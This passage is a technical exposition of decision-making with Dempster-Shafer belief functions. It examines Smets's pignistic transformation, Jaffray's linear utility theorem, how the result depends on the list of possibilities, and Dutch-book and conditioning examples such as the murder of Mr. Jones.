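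This proof does not use the premise that the transformation leaves a probability unchanged. For belief functions, that premise follows from the others, since the mass of a one-element set can only be assigned to that element. Smets omits it from his 2000 article, which derives the rule from linearity, anonymity and zero probability for impossible events. In the 1989 paper, he uses it earlier in the argument, where he considers ordinary probabilities to rule out a distorted scale.

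The investor's masses represent evidence about the economy rather than the chances of a coin toss. The argument still applies to them because it makes the betting probability depend only on the belief function. If a lottery over messages would lead to the same belief function as the investor's evidence, the investor must bet as if that lottery had taken place. This fits Shafer's random-code interpretation well. Someone who wants to treat known chances differently from judgements of reliability would reject this step.

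### Dropping one premise at a time

To see what each premise contributes, we can look for rules that satisfy the others. Here are three such rules and BetP, applied to the investor's masses:

| Rule | ω1 | ω2 | ω3 | Premise it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (BetP) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | None |
| All mass to the first-listed element | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | Anonymity |
| Undivided mass spread over the whole frame | 0.567 | 0.167 | 0.267 | Zero for impossible elements |
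| Normalized plausibility | 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.222 | Linearity |

Suppose we always give the mass of a focal set to whichever of its elements is listed first. The masses on {ω1, ω2} and Ω then both go to ω1. This rule is linear because it treats each focal set separately and in a fixed way. It also gives impossible elements zero and leaves a belief function unchanged if it is already a probability. But if the investor lists the same scenarios in reverse order, the mass on {ω1, ω2} goes to ω2 and the mass on Ω goes to ω3. The result is then (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), so the order of the list changes how the investor would bet.

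Another rule keeps the mass of one-element sets in place and spreads all other mass equally over the whole frame. It is linear and anonymous, and it leaves probabilities unchanged. But if the investor learns for certain that the truth is ω1 or ω2, this rule still gives ω3 a probability of 1/3. A third rule gives every scenario a probability of 1/3 whatever the evidence. It is also linear and anonymous, so those two properties don't guarantee that evidence affects the bets.

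Normalized plausibility, an alternative to BetP, divides the plausibility of each element by the sum of all the plausibilities. For the investor, the plausibilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 1.8. The rule doesn't depend on how the elements are named, gives impossible elements zero and leaves probabilities unchanged, but it isn't linear. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether G or J visits. G certainly wants coke, while J wants wine or beer and the host has no idea which. Normalized plausibility gives coke a probability of 1 if G comes and 0 if J comes, which average to 1/2. But the merged mass function has 0.5 on {coke} and 0.5 on {wine, beer}, so all three drinks have a plausibility of 0.5 and the rule gives each of them 1/3, even though the probability that the visitor wants coke is 1/2.

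A rule can fail linearity even if it always selects a distribution from the credal set. One example is the rule that selects the distribution with the greatest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the evidence permits. For the investor, this is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Now suppose a fair coin decides between certainty of coke and complete ignorance about the three drinks. Applying the rule to each case and averaging the results gives coke 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Averaging the two belief functions first leaves only the constraint that coke has probability at least 1/2, and the rule then gives coke exactly 1/2.

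Linearity therefore excludes some reasonable-looking rules, but it doesn't single out BetP. Denœux and *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* both describe BetP as the only transformation that satisfies linearity, but the rule that favours the first-listed element also satisfies it, as do infinitely many others. On a frame of three elements, a linear rule that keeps mass within its focal sets needs one number to divide the mass of each of the three pairs and two to divide the mass of the triple. All five numbers are free until anonymity fixes them. The wording may come from Smets, who writes in 2000 that the agreement between the host's two calculations makes the transformation unique, before adding anonymity and the impossible-event condition as "technical axioms".

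### Insufficient reason as a premise

Anonymity matters because it makes the shares equal. On its own, it means only that names don't matter, which few people would dispute. But combined with the premise that the betting probability depends only on the belief function, it amounts to the principle of insufficient reason.

A witness saw one of two identical twins leave a building. If all the mass is on the pair, BetP gives each twin 1/2. Suppose a detective instead always divides this mass 2 to 1 in favour of the twin who works in the building. If the twins exchanged names, the detective would exchange the weights too, so the rule doesn't favour either name. But it uses information that isn't in the belief function. On Smets's premises, the detective should include the job as evidence in the belief function before calculating any odds.

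Anyone with prior weights for the possibilities can use a similar rule. Suppose the investor thinks ω1 is twice as likely as each of the other scenarios and divides the mass of every focal set in proportion to these weights. The mass of 0.2 on {ω1, ω2} is then split 2 to 1, the mass of 0.3 on Ω is split 2 to 1 to 1, and the probabilities are about (0.683, 0.142, 0.175). This rule is linear, gives impossible elements zero probability and leaves probabilities unchanged. The investor gets the same odds whether the rule is applied before or after two belief states are merged, so the argument from the coin is not an objection to it.

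Smets (2013), in *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities*, a paper first presented in 1994, writes that using any probability other than BetP would make a person's betting irrational. The example of the investor with prior weights shows that this claim is too strong. A non-linear rule can fairly be criticized for making combined bets inconsistent, but a rule that divides mass into unequal shares can be consistent. The argument against unequal shares assumes that the belief function already contains all the relevant information.

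In an example from the same paper, BetP gives the same probability as an older use of insufficient reason, the uniform prior. Suppose a random process produces success or failure, and a person knows only that the chance of success lies between two bounds, say 0.2 and 0.6. Smets derives a belief of 0.2 in success and 0.4 in failure, with the other 0.4 uncommitted. Dividing the uncommitted belief equally gives success a probability of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, the midpoint of the interval. A Bayesian who considered all chances between 0.2 and 0.6 equally likely would get the same number. Smets says that the agreement is a coincidence and that his derivation doesn't assume such a prior. The belief function indeed commits the person to no view about where in the interval the chance lies. But the two people would behave identically in a single bet on the next outcome, and a critic who considers the uniform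 prior arbitrary has the same reason to object to Smets's odds.

Equal shares also have a more modest defence. If a person has no evidence and must state a single probability distribution, only an equal one avoids favouring some possibility without a reason in the evidence. This defence applies only when a single distribution is needed, and it gives no reason to believe that the possibilities are equally likely.

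### The argument from expected utility

In one of his last articles, Smets (2005) returned to the linearity requirement and argued that it is "not ad hoc but unavoidable" for anyone who accepts expected utility theory. In his annotated publication list, *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, he describes the article as a proof that the transformation is "compulsory".

The host's case shows the link between expected utility and linearity. Before the toss, the expected utility of buying wine is the average of its expected utility if G comes and its expected utility if J comes. The host could also merge the beliefs about the two friends, transform the result and calculate the expected utility from that. If the transformation isn't linear, the two methods will give different probabilities for some event under some pair of belief states. A ticket on that event then has two values for the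 same person at the same time.

Suppose, for example, that G certainly wants coke and J certainly doesn't. Under normalized plausibility, a ticket that pays 1 unit for coke is worth 1/2 by one method and 1/3 by the other. At a price of 0.4, the host should buy the ticket by the first method and refuse it by the second. A bookmaker could exploit the difference, because a ticket on coke and a ticket on G's winning the toss pay in exactly the same cases.

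This reasoning assumes more than the usual rule of maximizing expected utility for a given probability. It assumes that each belief state determines one betting probability, whatever the decision or the utilities. It also assumes that the host's merged belief is the average of the two separate beliefs, and that once the coin has landed, the host will bet on each friend's drink using the probability for that friend.

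For the coin toss, transforming and conditioning give the same result in either order, as the last assumption requires, although Smets holds that the order usually matters. The coin's chances are known, so every focal set of the combined belief lies entirely within "G comes" or entirely within "J comes". When the host learns the result of the toss, some focal sets therefore drop out and the others stay intact.

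Denœux and Shenoy call Smets's derivation of linearity from expected utility "quite technical and not very compelling". But linearity seems hard to avoid if we grant that a belief state determines a single betting probability and that chances mix beliefs in the usual way. The first assumption is much easier to dispute, because a person can make consistent choices about lotteries over belief states without having a single betting probability.

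### Jaffray's theorem

Jaffray's *Linear utility theory for belief functions*, published in 1989, the same year as Smets's first derivation, contains a theorem that shows how this is possible. Jaffray applied von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms directly to belief functions. The objects of choice are mass functions over outcomes. If a person has a belief function over the states, each act leads to such a mass function. For example, if a focal set of states has a mass of 0.3 and the act can produce any of three outcomes, depending on which state in the set is the true one, the set of those three outcomes receives that 0.3.

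Jaffray makes three assumptions about a person's preferences:

- The person can rank any two mass functions, and the ranking is transitive.
- If m1 is better than m2 and m2 is better than m3, some mixture of m1 and m3 is better than m2, and some other mixture of them is worse than m2.
- If m1 is better than m2, then mixing both with the same m3 in the same proportion doesn't reverse or remove the preference.

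He proved that preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a utility function of the form

U(m) = Σ m(A) U(A), over all non-empty sets of outcomes A,

with U(A) as the value of knowing only that the outcome will come from A.

Jaffray's theorem closely resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but its lotteries can also have indefinite prizes, of the kind "one of these outcomes, with no further information". The axioms concern only how prizes are mixed, so the value of a mixture is still an average of the values of its prizes. They don't relate the value of an indefinite prize to the values of the outcomes in it.

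As a result, several criteria in Denœux's review satisfy the axioms, including lower and upper expected utility, any weighted average of the two, and the pignistic criterion applied to outcomes. These criteria are all linear in the masses and differ only in U(A).

The investor's two tickets show how much freedom this leaves. One pays 1 unit of utility if ω2 occurs, and the other pays 1 unit if ω3 occurs. Let v be the value of the set {win, lose}, on a scale where winning is worth 1 and losing 0. The ticket on ω2 is worth 0.5v, because half of the mass goes to {win, lose} and half to a definite loss. The ticket on ω3 is worth 0.1 + 0.3v, because a mass of 0.1 goes to a definite win, 0.3 to {win, lose} and 0.6 to a definite loss.

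| Value of {win, lose} | Ticket on ω2 | Ticket on ω3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.19 | ω3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Either |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.31 | ω2 |

A cautious investor prefers ω3, which has some evidence specifically in its favour, while a bolder one prefers ω2, which has more mass that might turn out to support it. Both preferences satisfy all of Jaffray's axioms.

The freedom means that the person has to state more values. With four possible outcomes there are 15 non-empty sets, so after fixing the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, the person still has to state 13 values, while the pignistic criterion needs only the utilities of the two intermediate outcomes. Jaffray reduced this number with a further axiom of dominance, which makes the value of a set depend only on its worst and best members. Coletti, Petturiti and Vantaggi (2015), in *Rationality Principles for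 Preferences on Belief Functions*, do not assume that a person can rank all mass functions. They give conditions under which an incomplete set of comparisons is compatible with a linear utility, or with a Choquet expected utility, which generalizes expected utility to non-additive measures such as belief functions.

Denœux and Shenoy question whether Jaffray's theorem applies to belief functions that people combine by Dempster's rule. In *Généralisation du critère de l'utilité espérée aux choix dans l'incertain régulier*, Jaffray (1989) derived a criterion for a broader class of situations, in which the information is compatible with a set of probability distributions and can be summarized by their lower bounds. Denœux and Shenoy point out that he also justified the axioms for belief functions by reading belief as a lower bound on probability, which conflicts with Dempster's rule. Their own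 axioms, which use Dempster's rule, lead to the same formula if the person can match every uncertain prospect with an ordinary lottery between the best and worst outcomes.

The two interpretations give the same result for the coin. If belief is a lower bound on probability, the lowest probability that the visitor wants coke is the average of the lowest probabilities for G and J, which is the averaged belief. If the host uses Dempster's rule to combine the coin's chances with the beliefs about each friend, half of each friend's mass function stays attached to that friend's visit. Ignoring who the visitor is then gives the last column of the host's table. The interpretations conflict over other kinds of new information, so their conflict is not a reason to avoid mixtures here.

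### One probability for every act

Smets and Jaffray therefore agree that value should be linear in the masses. Smets also requires every act's value to be its expected utility under the same probability distribution, which the belief function determines independently of the acts and the utilities of their outcomes.

Lower expected utility doesn't meet this condition, because the pessimist's implicit probabilities change with the act. For stock f1, whose utilities are 37, 25 and 23, the pessimist assigns the mass of {ω1, ω2} to ω2 and the mass of Ω to ω3, which gives the distribution (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). For stock f4, whose utilities are 22, 76 and 25, the pessimist assigns both masses to ω1, which gives (0.9, 0, 0.1). The probabilities also change across three tickets that each pay 1 unit in a different scenario. The tickets' lower expected utilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.1, which add up to 0.5.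 Under a single probability distribution, they would add up to 1, as BetP's 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 do.

If a single distribution must be used, the value of an act when we know only that the state lies in A must be a weighted average of the act's utilities in A, with the same weights for every act. The weights can still be unequal, as they are for the investor with prior weights. Anonymity makes them equal, which completes the argument for BetP.

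Separating odds from utilities is useful because an analyst can report the same betting probabilities to clients with different aims, and each client can use them to work out the best act. But Jaffray's axioms do not require this separation, and the cautious investor has no reason to accept it. A low value for {win, lose} reflects a dislike of unknown odds, which a rule with fixed equal weights cannot represent.

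Smets does have an advantage in a case where Jaffray's approach leaves out too much. Suppose the investor is completely ignorant about the three scenarios and can choose between a ticket that pays if ω1 occurs and a ticket that pays if ω1 or ω2 occurs. With either ticket, the investor knows only that the outcome will be a win or a loss, so both produce the same mass function over outcomes, and Jaffray's formula must value them equally. This follows from an assumption that Denœux calls neutrality, under which two acts are equally good if they produce the same mass function over outcomes. BetP, computed over the scenarios, values the tickets at 1/3 and 2/3, and so favours the second, which pays whenever the first does and also in ω2. These values depend on the investor having listed exactly three scenarios.

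## How the answer depends on the list of possibilities

BetP divides the mass of each focal set equally among its elements, so the result depends on how many elements the set has, which is partly up to the person who draws up the frame. They can refine the frame by replacing one possibility with several finer ones, without learning anything about which of them is true. Every focal set that contained the old possibility then contains all the new ones. The belief and plausibility of every event on the old list stay the same, but the pignistic probabilities usually change.

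### Life on Mars

Denœux gives an example in which the investor is completely ignorant about the three economic scenarios. The pignistic criterion then ranks the stocks by their plain averages, and f4 narrowly beats f2. The investor could split ω1 into two states, "ω1 occurs and there is life on Mars" and "ω1 occurs and there is no life on Mars", with each stock paying the same in both.

| Stock | Average over ω1, ω2, ω3 | Average with ω1 split in two | Average with every scenario split in two |
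|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 28.3 | 30.5 | 28.3 |
| f2 | 40.3 | 42.5 | 40.3 |
| f3 | 33.7 | 26.25 | 33.7 |
| f4 | 41.0 | 36.25 | 41.0 |

Splitting ω1 into two states raises its total probability from 1/3 to 1/2. This favours stock f2, which yields 49 in that scenario, over stock f4, which yields 22. If the investor later learns that there is no life on Mars, one of the two new states drops out and f4 is best again, so the investor would buy f4 instead.

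The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proposed ruling this out by requiring that deleting a duplicate state never change which acts are best. They called a state a duplicate if every available act has the same outcome in it as in some other state. Both ranking by plain averages and the pignistic criterion violate this requirement.

A defender of equal shares can answer that the example's list is lopsided. If life on Mars has nothing to do with the economy, the question divides ω2 and ω3 as well as ω1, so the investor should list six states. The last column of the table shows that the averages then return to their old values. The same is true for any mass function, because if every state splits into k versions, a focal set with n states becomes one with kn elements, k from each original state, and each original state still gets 1/n of the set's mass. This answer only covers questions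 that divide all the states equally, and many don't. An investor might know of two kinds of recession and only one kind of boom, and the theory doesn't determine whether "recession" should count once or twice.

Evidence reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. With the investor's original masses, splitting ω1 in two changes BetP from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to about (0.683, 0.142, 0.175). The 0.4 on {ω1} still goes entirely to ω1, and the split changes only how the masses ω1 shares with other scenarios are divided. Stock f2 remains first, at 43.8, but f1 rises from 31.8 to 32.9 and f4 falls from 33.4 to 30.2, so f1 now ranks above f4.

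The new probabilities are the same as those of the investor with prior weights, who considers ω1 twice as likely as each of the other scenarios. Listing a possibility twice has the same effect as doubling its prior weight. The anonymity premise excludes unequal weights on a given list but does not restrict the list itself, so refining the list can reintroduce them.

### How far refinement can move the result

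Wilson (1993), in *Decision-making with belief functions and pignistic probabilities*, argued that because the choice of frame is often largely arbitrary, it is natural to consider all refinements of the frame. Wilson proved that an act's pignistic expected utility ranges between its lower and upper expected utility across these refinements.

To make f2 look as bad as possible, we list its worst scenario most often and its best least often. It yields 2 in ω3, 49 in ω1 and 70 in ω2, so we list 10,000 versions of ω3, 100 of ω1 and one of ω2. Nearly all of the mass on Ω then goes to ω3, and nearly all of the mass on {ω1, ω2} to ω1. This gives f2 an expected utility of 30.4, close to its lower expected utility of 30.2. More extreme ratios bring it closer, though no finite list reaches the bound. Reversing the proportions brings f2 close to its upper expected utility of 54.8.

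Denœux points out that the pignistic criterion doesn't seem to depend on any parameter, which may explain much of its appeal in applications. Using a weighted average of lower and upper expected utility, by contrast, requires choosing a degree of caution. But a person who is free to choose the list of possibilities can use the pignistic criterion to get any value strictly between the lower and upper expected utility, at least to a close approximation.

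Two acts whose ranges overlap may still have a fixed order, because any comparison must use the same list for both. Wilson's theorem covers this case too if we apply it to the difference between the acts. For f1 minus f2, the utilities are −12, −45 and 21, and the upper expectation counts each focal set at its highest difference: 0.4 × (−12) + 0.2 × (−12) + 0.1 × 21 + 0.3 × 21 = 1.2. The other differences work the same way:

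| Difference | In ω1, ω2, ω3 | Lower expectation | Pignistic expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 − f2 | −12, −45, 21 | −25.2 | −12.0 | 1.2 |
| f3 − f2 | −45, 26, −1 | −40.6 | −22.0 | −5.1 |
| f4 − f2 | −27, 6, 23 | −22.0 | −10.4 | −0.4 |

The upper expectations of f3 minus f2 and f4 minus f2 are both negative, so no refinement makes f3 or f4 better than f2. But some refinement makes f1 better than f2, even though on the original list f1 is further behind f2 than f4 is. The size of an act's lead under BetP therefore doesn't show whether the act would still lead if the list changed.

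Reversing the ranking of f1 and f2 takes a list of at least 199 states. For example, with 10 versions of ω1, one of ω2 and 200 of ω3, the probabilities are about (0.596, 0.020, 0.384), and f1 beats f2 by 31.38 to 31.35. An investor with this evidence can therefore buy f2 without worrying much about how the possibilities are listed, whereas under complete ignorance a single split was enough to change the best stock.

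### Smets's betting frame

Smets knew that BetP depends on the frame and made this dependence part of the theory. Before making a decision, a person chooses a betting frame, which is the list of possibilities for that decision, and computes BetP over it. Smets and Kennes illustrate this in their 1994 article with the example of a guard in a large power plant. Zhou and Feng retell the example in *Extend Transferable Belief Models with Probabilistic Priors*.

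Two alarms are on, and the guard has never heard of either. According to the instruction book, the first alarm is on exactly when circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the second exactly when circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. The guard knows nothing else about either circuit, so both mass functions are vacuous. Equal division gives C1 a probability of 1/2 and D1 a probability of 1/3. On the next page, the guard reads that circuit C is in state C1 exactly when circuit D is in state D1, so C2 is equivalent to "D2 or D3".

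A Bayesian must now give C1 and D1 the same probability and therefore revise at least one of the two numbers. Smets requires only that equivalent propositions receive the same belief, and C1 and D1 both already have a belief of 0. Their pignistic probabilities can differ because they depend on the betting frame as well as the beliefs.

This reply is right that the belief function is the same on both lists, but it is less helpful to a guard who has to act. Suppose a repair is worth making only if the probability of C1 is above 0.4. The guard should then make the repair when thinking about circuit C but not when thinking about circuit D, although both descriptions refer to the same event. Denœux objects that it isn't always clear how a person should choose the betting frame.

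### What could settle the choice

One natural proposal is to distinguish only possibilities that affect the payoffs, but then the list depends on which acts are available. If only the stocks are available, the investor merges the two versions of ω1, since no stock's payoff depends on whether there is life on Mars. Suppose someone then offers the completely ignorant investor a ticket that pays 1 unit of utility if ω1 occurs and there is life on Mars. The investor now has to list both versions, because the ticket pays in only one of them. This changes the best act from f4 to f2, although the ticket itself is worth only 0.25.

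This breaks another of Arrow and Hurwicz's requirements. If some of the best acts in a larger set are also available in a smaller one, they should be exactly the best acts in the smaller set. Here f2 is the only best act when the ticket is on offer, so it should also be best without the ticket, but f4 is best instead. Arrow and Hurwicz also required that relabelling acts and states make no difference and that the choice respect dominance. They proved that, under some regularity assumptions, any rule for complete ignorance that meets all four requirements must consider only the worst and best outcomes of each act. No rule that averages over states can meet all four, however one chooses the list.

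The investor's price for a ticket on a single outcome also depends on which other tickets are for sale. If the only ticket pays when ω1 occurs, the payoffs distinguish just two possibilities, "ω1" and "not ω1". The investor's masses on this shorter list are 0.4 on "ω1", 0.1 on "not ω1" and 0.5 on the two together, because the focal sets {ω1, ω2} and Ω overlap both. Dividing the 0.5 equally gives ω1 a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.6. If the only ticket is on ω2, the probability of ω2 is 0.25 instead of 0.2, and the same is true for ω3.

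Another proposal is to base the list of possibilities on the evidence. In the 1994 paper on partly known chances, Smets discusses a random process with three outcomes, A, B and C. A person knows that the chance of A is exactly 0.5 but not how the other 0.5 divides between B and C. Smets derives a mass of 1/3 on {A}, 1/6 on {A, B}, 1/6 on {A, C}, 1/4 on {B, C} and 1/12 on all three outcomes. Dividing each mass equally among the outcomes in its set gives A a probability of 19/36, or about 0.53, instead of the known 0.5. Smets calls it "erroneous" to use the outcomes as the betting frame in such cases. The evidence is about which chances govern the process, so each possibility should be a pair consisting of a set of chances and an outcome. With that frame, BetP gives A exactly 0.5.

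The known chance of A lets us check the frame here, but the guard has no such check. Smets's larger frame also has infinitely many elements, so we can't count them to divide the mass equally. Smets divides it by area instead, and area depends on the scale. In the earlier example, where the chance of success was between 0.2 and 0.6, dividing the mass evenly along the scale of chances gives a probability of success of 0.4. The person could instead describe the process by the chance of two successes in a row, which is the square of the first chance and lies between 0.04 and 0.36. Dividing the mass evenly along that scale gives a probability of a single success of about 0.43.

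Another way to avoid dependence on the list of possibilities is to give each possibility a prior weight and, when one is split, divide its weight among the new versions. Refinement then can't change the probabilities of the original events, because each original possibility keeps the same total weight. BetP is sensitive to splitting because it gives every new version a full weight. But someone has to supply the prior weights, which equal shares were meant to make unnecessary.

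Zhou and Feng develop a version of this idea with a prior probability over the states. They multiply the mass of each focal set by the set's prior probability, rescale the products to sum to one, and divide each set's mass among its elements in proportion to the prior. With a uniform prior, the investor gets the normalized plausibilities (0.5, 0.278, 0.222), which differ from BetP. Zhou and Feng then keep the betting probabilities the same on a shorter list by choosing the prior for that list. The guard who starts with equal priors for D1, D2 and D3 must use priors of 1/3 for C1 and 2/3 for C2, so C1 and D1 both get 1/3.

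The guard's odds now agree, but only because the calculation started from circuit D. A guard who started from circuit C with equal priors could give D1 a prior of 1/2 and reach 1/2 for both. The prior on the shorter list also depends on the evidence. If the investor merges ω2 and ω3, Zhou and Feng's formula requires priors of 0.4 for ω1 and 0.6 for the merged state. Under complete ignorance, it would require 1/3 and 2/3. The investor would have to recalculate this prior whenever new evidence arrived, so it doesn't represent an opinion held before the evidence.

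Some applications have a conventional list of possibilities, such as the six faces of a die or the ten categories of an image-sorting program. A person can use that list and still try a few other reasonable ones. If the same act is best on all of them, the choice of frame matters little. When the best act depends on the list, as it does for the guard, BetP adds an assumption that the evidence doesn't support.

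### States or outcomes

Even with a settled list of states, it matters whether a person divides the mass among states or among outcomes. Several states may lead to the same outcome, which counts only once in a division among outcomes. As in the earlier case with utilities of 0, 9 and 10, such a division can favour a dominated act. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* gives a fuller example with prizes of 0, 1, 999 and 1,000 dollars. There are four states, and the person is completely ignorant about which is true. Taking dollars as the measure of utility, the two methods give these values for two pairs of acts:

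| Act | Prizes in the four states | Possible prizes | Average over prizes | Average over states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0, 1, 1000, 1000 | 0, 1, 1000 | 333.67 | 500.25 |
| g | 0, 0, 999, 1000 | 0, 999, 1000 | 666.33 | 499.75 |
| f′ | 0, 1, 1, 1000 | 0, 1, 1000 | 333.67 | 250.50 |
| g′ | 0, 999, 1000, 1000 | 0, 999, 1000 | 666.33 | 749.75 |

Act f dominates g, since it pays 1 dollar more in the second and third states and the same in the others. Yet averaging over prizes gives g almost twice the value of f. Averaging over states correctly ranks f higher. In the other pair, g′ dominates f′, and both methods rank g′ higher.

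Acts f and f′ have the same possible prizes, as do g and g′. So a method that uses only the possible prizes must rank f against g in the same way as f′ against g′. If it ranks {0, 1, 1000} strictly higher than {0, 999, 1000}, it ranks the dominated act higher in the second pair, and if it ranks {0, 999, 1000} strictly higher, it ranks the dominated act higher in the first. Denœux and Shenoy conclude that indifference between the two sets seems to be the only rational option, although they admit that this looks counterintuitive at first.

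Jaffray's dominance axiom, which compares sets only by their worst and best outcomes, makes this general. Suppose the worst outcome in set A is at least as good as the worst in set B, and the best in A is at least as good as the best in B. Pairing every outcome in A with the worst outcome in B, and every outcome in B with the best outcome in A, gives the states for two matching acts. In each state, the first act yields the outcome from A and the second yields the outcome from B. The first act is then at least as good as the second in every state, and together the states include every outcome in both sets.

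The axiom therefore makes {0, 1, 1000} and {0, 999, 1000} equally good, which rules out averaging over outcomes. The value of a set can still depend on a person's caution, which Jaffray measured with a pessimism index α. A person with index α is indifferent between the set and a lottery that gives its worst outcome with probability α and its best outcome otherwise. With α = 0.5, both sets of prizes are worth 500.

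The axiom doesn't exclude averaging over states, because its justification depends on neutrality, the assumption that only the mass function over outcomes matters. A person who averages over states rejects neutrality and gives f and f′ different values. Wakker (1999), in *Dempster-Belief Functions Are Based on the Principle of Complete Ignorance*, argues that a "principle of complete ignorance" is central to decisions with Dempster's belief functions, and Denœux and Shenoy identify this principle with neutrality. Wakker's argument concerns belief functions that arise when a random message comes first, with known probabilities, and then one of the states consistent with it turns out to be true. Smets can resist the conclusion because he developed the transferable belief model without an underlying probabilistic model of this kind.

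Averaging over outcomes has the advantage that splitting ω1 according to whether there is life on Mars doesn't change any stock's possible outcomes, so f4 remains the best stock under complete ignorance. But outcomes can be split too. If the prize of 1,000 dollars may come in cash or by cheque, and the person is indifferent between them, listing the two separately turns the three outcomes in {0, 1, 1000} into four and raises their average from 333.67 to 500.25.

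## Updating before or after the transformation, and Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Avoiding such a loss is the classic argument for betting according to a probability distribution, and Smets accepted that argument. BetP prevents a sure loss when all the bets are offered at one time. It is less clear whether it does so when a bookmaker offers some bets, waits until the person has learned something, and then offers the rest. Smets revises beliefs by Dempster's rule, which can change the betting odds in a way that Bayes's rule doesn't allow.

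### Bets made at one time

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the usual assumption that a person with a degree of belief q in a proposition will pay q for a ticket worth 1 if the proposition is true, and will also sell such a ticket for q. Suppose the investor used belief in this way. The belief in ω1 is 0.4 and the belief in "ω2 or ω3" is 0.1, so the investor would sell one ticket on each for a total of 0.5. Exactly one of the tickets will win, so the investor will have to pay out 1 and will lose 0.5 in every scenario.

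Under BetP the two prices are 0.6 and 0.4, and the investor breaks even. No collection of tickets can guarantee a loss if all the prices come from one probability distribution. Each trade then has an expected gain of zero under that distribution, so the whole collection does too, whereas a collection that lost money in every state would have a negative expected gain. This proof works for any probability distribution, so it is no reason to prefer equal shares to unequal ones.

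The Dutch book argument depends on the person buying and selling at the same price. *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (2017) points out that without this condition, many betting policies besides probabilities avoid a sure loss. For example, the investor could use belief as the buying price and plausibility as the selling price, paying at most 0.4 for a ticket on ω1 and selling one for no less than 0.9. No bookmaker can exploit someone who does this for every event. Smets and Kennes (1994; reprinted in Yager and Liu, *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*, 2007) set this option aside and consider only forced bets, as Bayesians usually do.

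Smets and Kennes also discuss an apparent Dutch book against their own model. Their example uses propositions with unknown content, but the same argument applies to the power-plant guard. Before learning how the two circuits are connected, the guard gives C1 a probability of 1/2 and "D2 or D3" a probability of 2/3. The guard therefore pays $0.45 for a ticket worth $1 if circuit C is in state C1, and $0.60 for one worth $1 if circuit D is in state D2 or D3. The guard then reads on the next page of the instruction book that C1 and D1 always occur together. Exactly one ticket will win, so the guard has paid $1.05 for a certain $1.

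Smets and Kennes reply that a guard who knows about the connection must choose a betting frame before accepting any bet. On the list C1, C2, the second ticket is worth only $0.50, and on the list D1, D2, D3, the first is worth only $0.33, so the guard will refuse one of the tickets in either case. A guard who bought both tickets before turning the page can't use this reply but has a better one. Six combinations of states were possible at the time, and both tickets would have won in two of them, C1 with D2 and C1 with D3. The loss was bad luck, and only a bookmaker who had already read the next page could have planned it. A Bayesian who considered the six combinations equally probable would have accepted the same prices and lost the same five cents.

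### The murder of Mr. Jones

Smets and Kennes use a murder case to show how their model and Bayes's rule diverge. A crime boss wants Mr. Jones dead and has three people in the waiting room: Peter, Paul and Mary. The boss throws a die to choose the killer, with an even number for a woman and an odd number for a man. A judge knows about this procedure, but doesn't know what the die showed or how the boss would have chosen between the two men. The judge's masses are

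m({Mary}) = 0.5, m({Peter, Paul}) = 0.5.

The judge then learns that Peter was at the police station at the time of the murder. Peter would certainly have gone there for an alibi if the boss had not picked him, so "Peter has an alibi" and "Peter is innocent" are equivalent in this story. The judge therefore learns nothing relevant to the case except that Peter is innocent.

The judge can now find the betting odds in two ways:

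| | Mary | Peter | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetP before the news | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Dempster's rule first, then equal shares | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Equal shares first, then Bayes's rule | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Dempster's rule moves the whole mass of 0.5 from {Peter, Paul} to {Paul}, so the odds between Mary and Paul are even. If the judge divides the mass first, Peter and Paul each receive 0.25. Bayes's rule then discards Peter's share and rescales the remaining 0.5 for Mary and 0.25 for Paul, which makes Mary twice as probable as Paul.

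The investor faces the same gap after learning that ω1 is impossible. This is how much of each focal set's mass remains before rescaling:

| Focal set | Mass | Left if conditioning comes first | Left if equal division comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| {ω1} | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| {ω1, ω2} | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| {ω3} | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ω | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Conditioning first gives ω2 a probability of about 0.58, as before, while dividing equally first gives ω2 and ω3 a probability of 1/2 each. So a ticket on ω2 is worth more than a ticket on ω3 if conditioning comes first, and the same if equal division does.

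In general, suppose a person learns that the truth lies in the set E. Conditioning first keeps the full mass of every focal set B that overlaps E, while dividing first keeps only the fraction |B ∩ E| / |B| of it, because the shares of elements outside E are discarded. The two orders agree if this fraction is the same for every focal set that overlaps E, as when the host learns which friend won the coin toss and the fraction is always 1.

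### Even odds or two to one

A Bayesian judge needs a probability x that Paul is the killer, assigned before the news about Peter. The new probability of Mary is then

P(Mary | Peter is innocent) = 0.5 / (0.5 + x).

We know from the die only that x lies between 0 and 0.5, so the answer could be anything from 1/2 to 1. Smets and Kennes object that the usual choice, x = 0.25, adds an assumption to the evidence, though they acknowledge a symmetry argument for it. If Paul had been the one with the alibi, the odds on the killer's sex should have been the same, and in the Bayesian calculation this requires x = 0.25. Their own method gives the same odds in both cases without any value for x, because the mass on the two men moves to whichever of them is still a suspect.

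To defend even odds, Smets and Kennes replace the die with a pack of cards, in which red means Mary and black means a man. All 26 black cards mean the same thing and none names Paul, so they conclude that it makes no sense to ask how many cards point to him. In their view, the dispute is about whether the fact that Peter might have been the killer matters for a bet on the killer's sex. They think it does not, but call the choice between the two sets of odds a matter of personal opinion.

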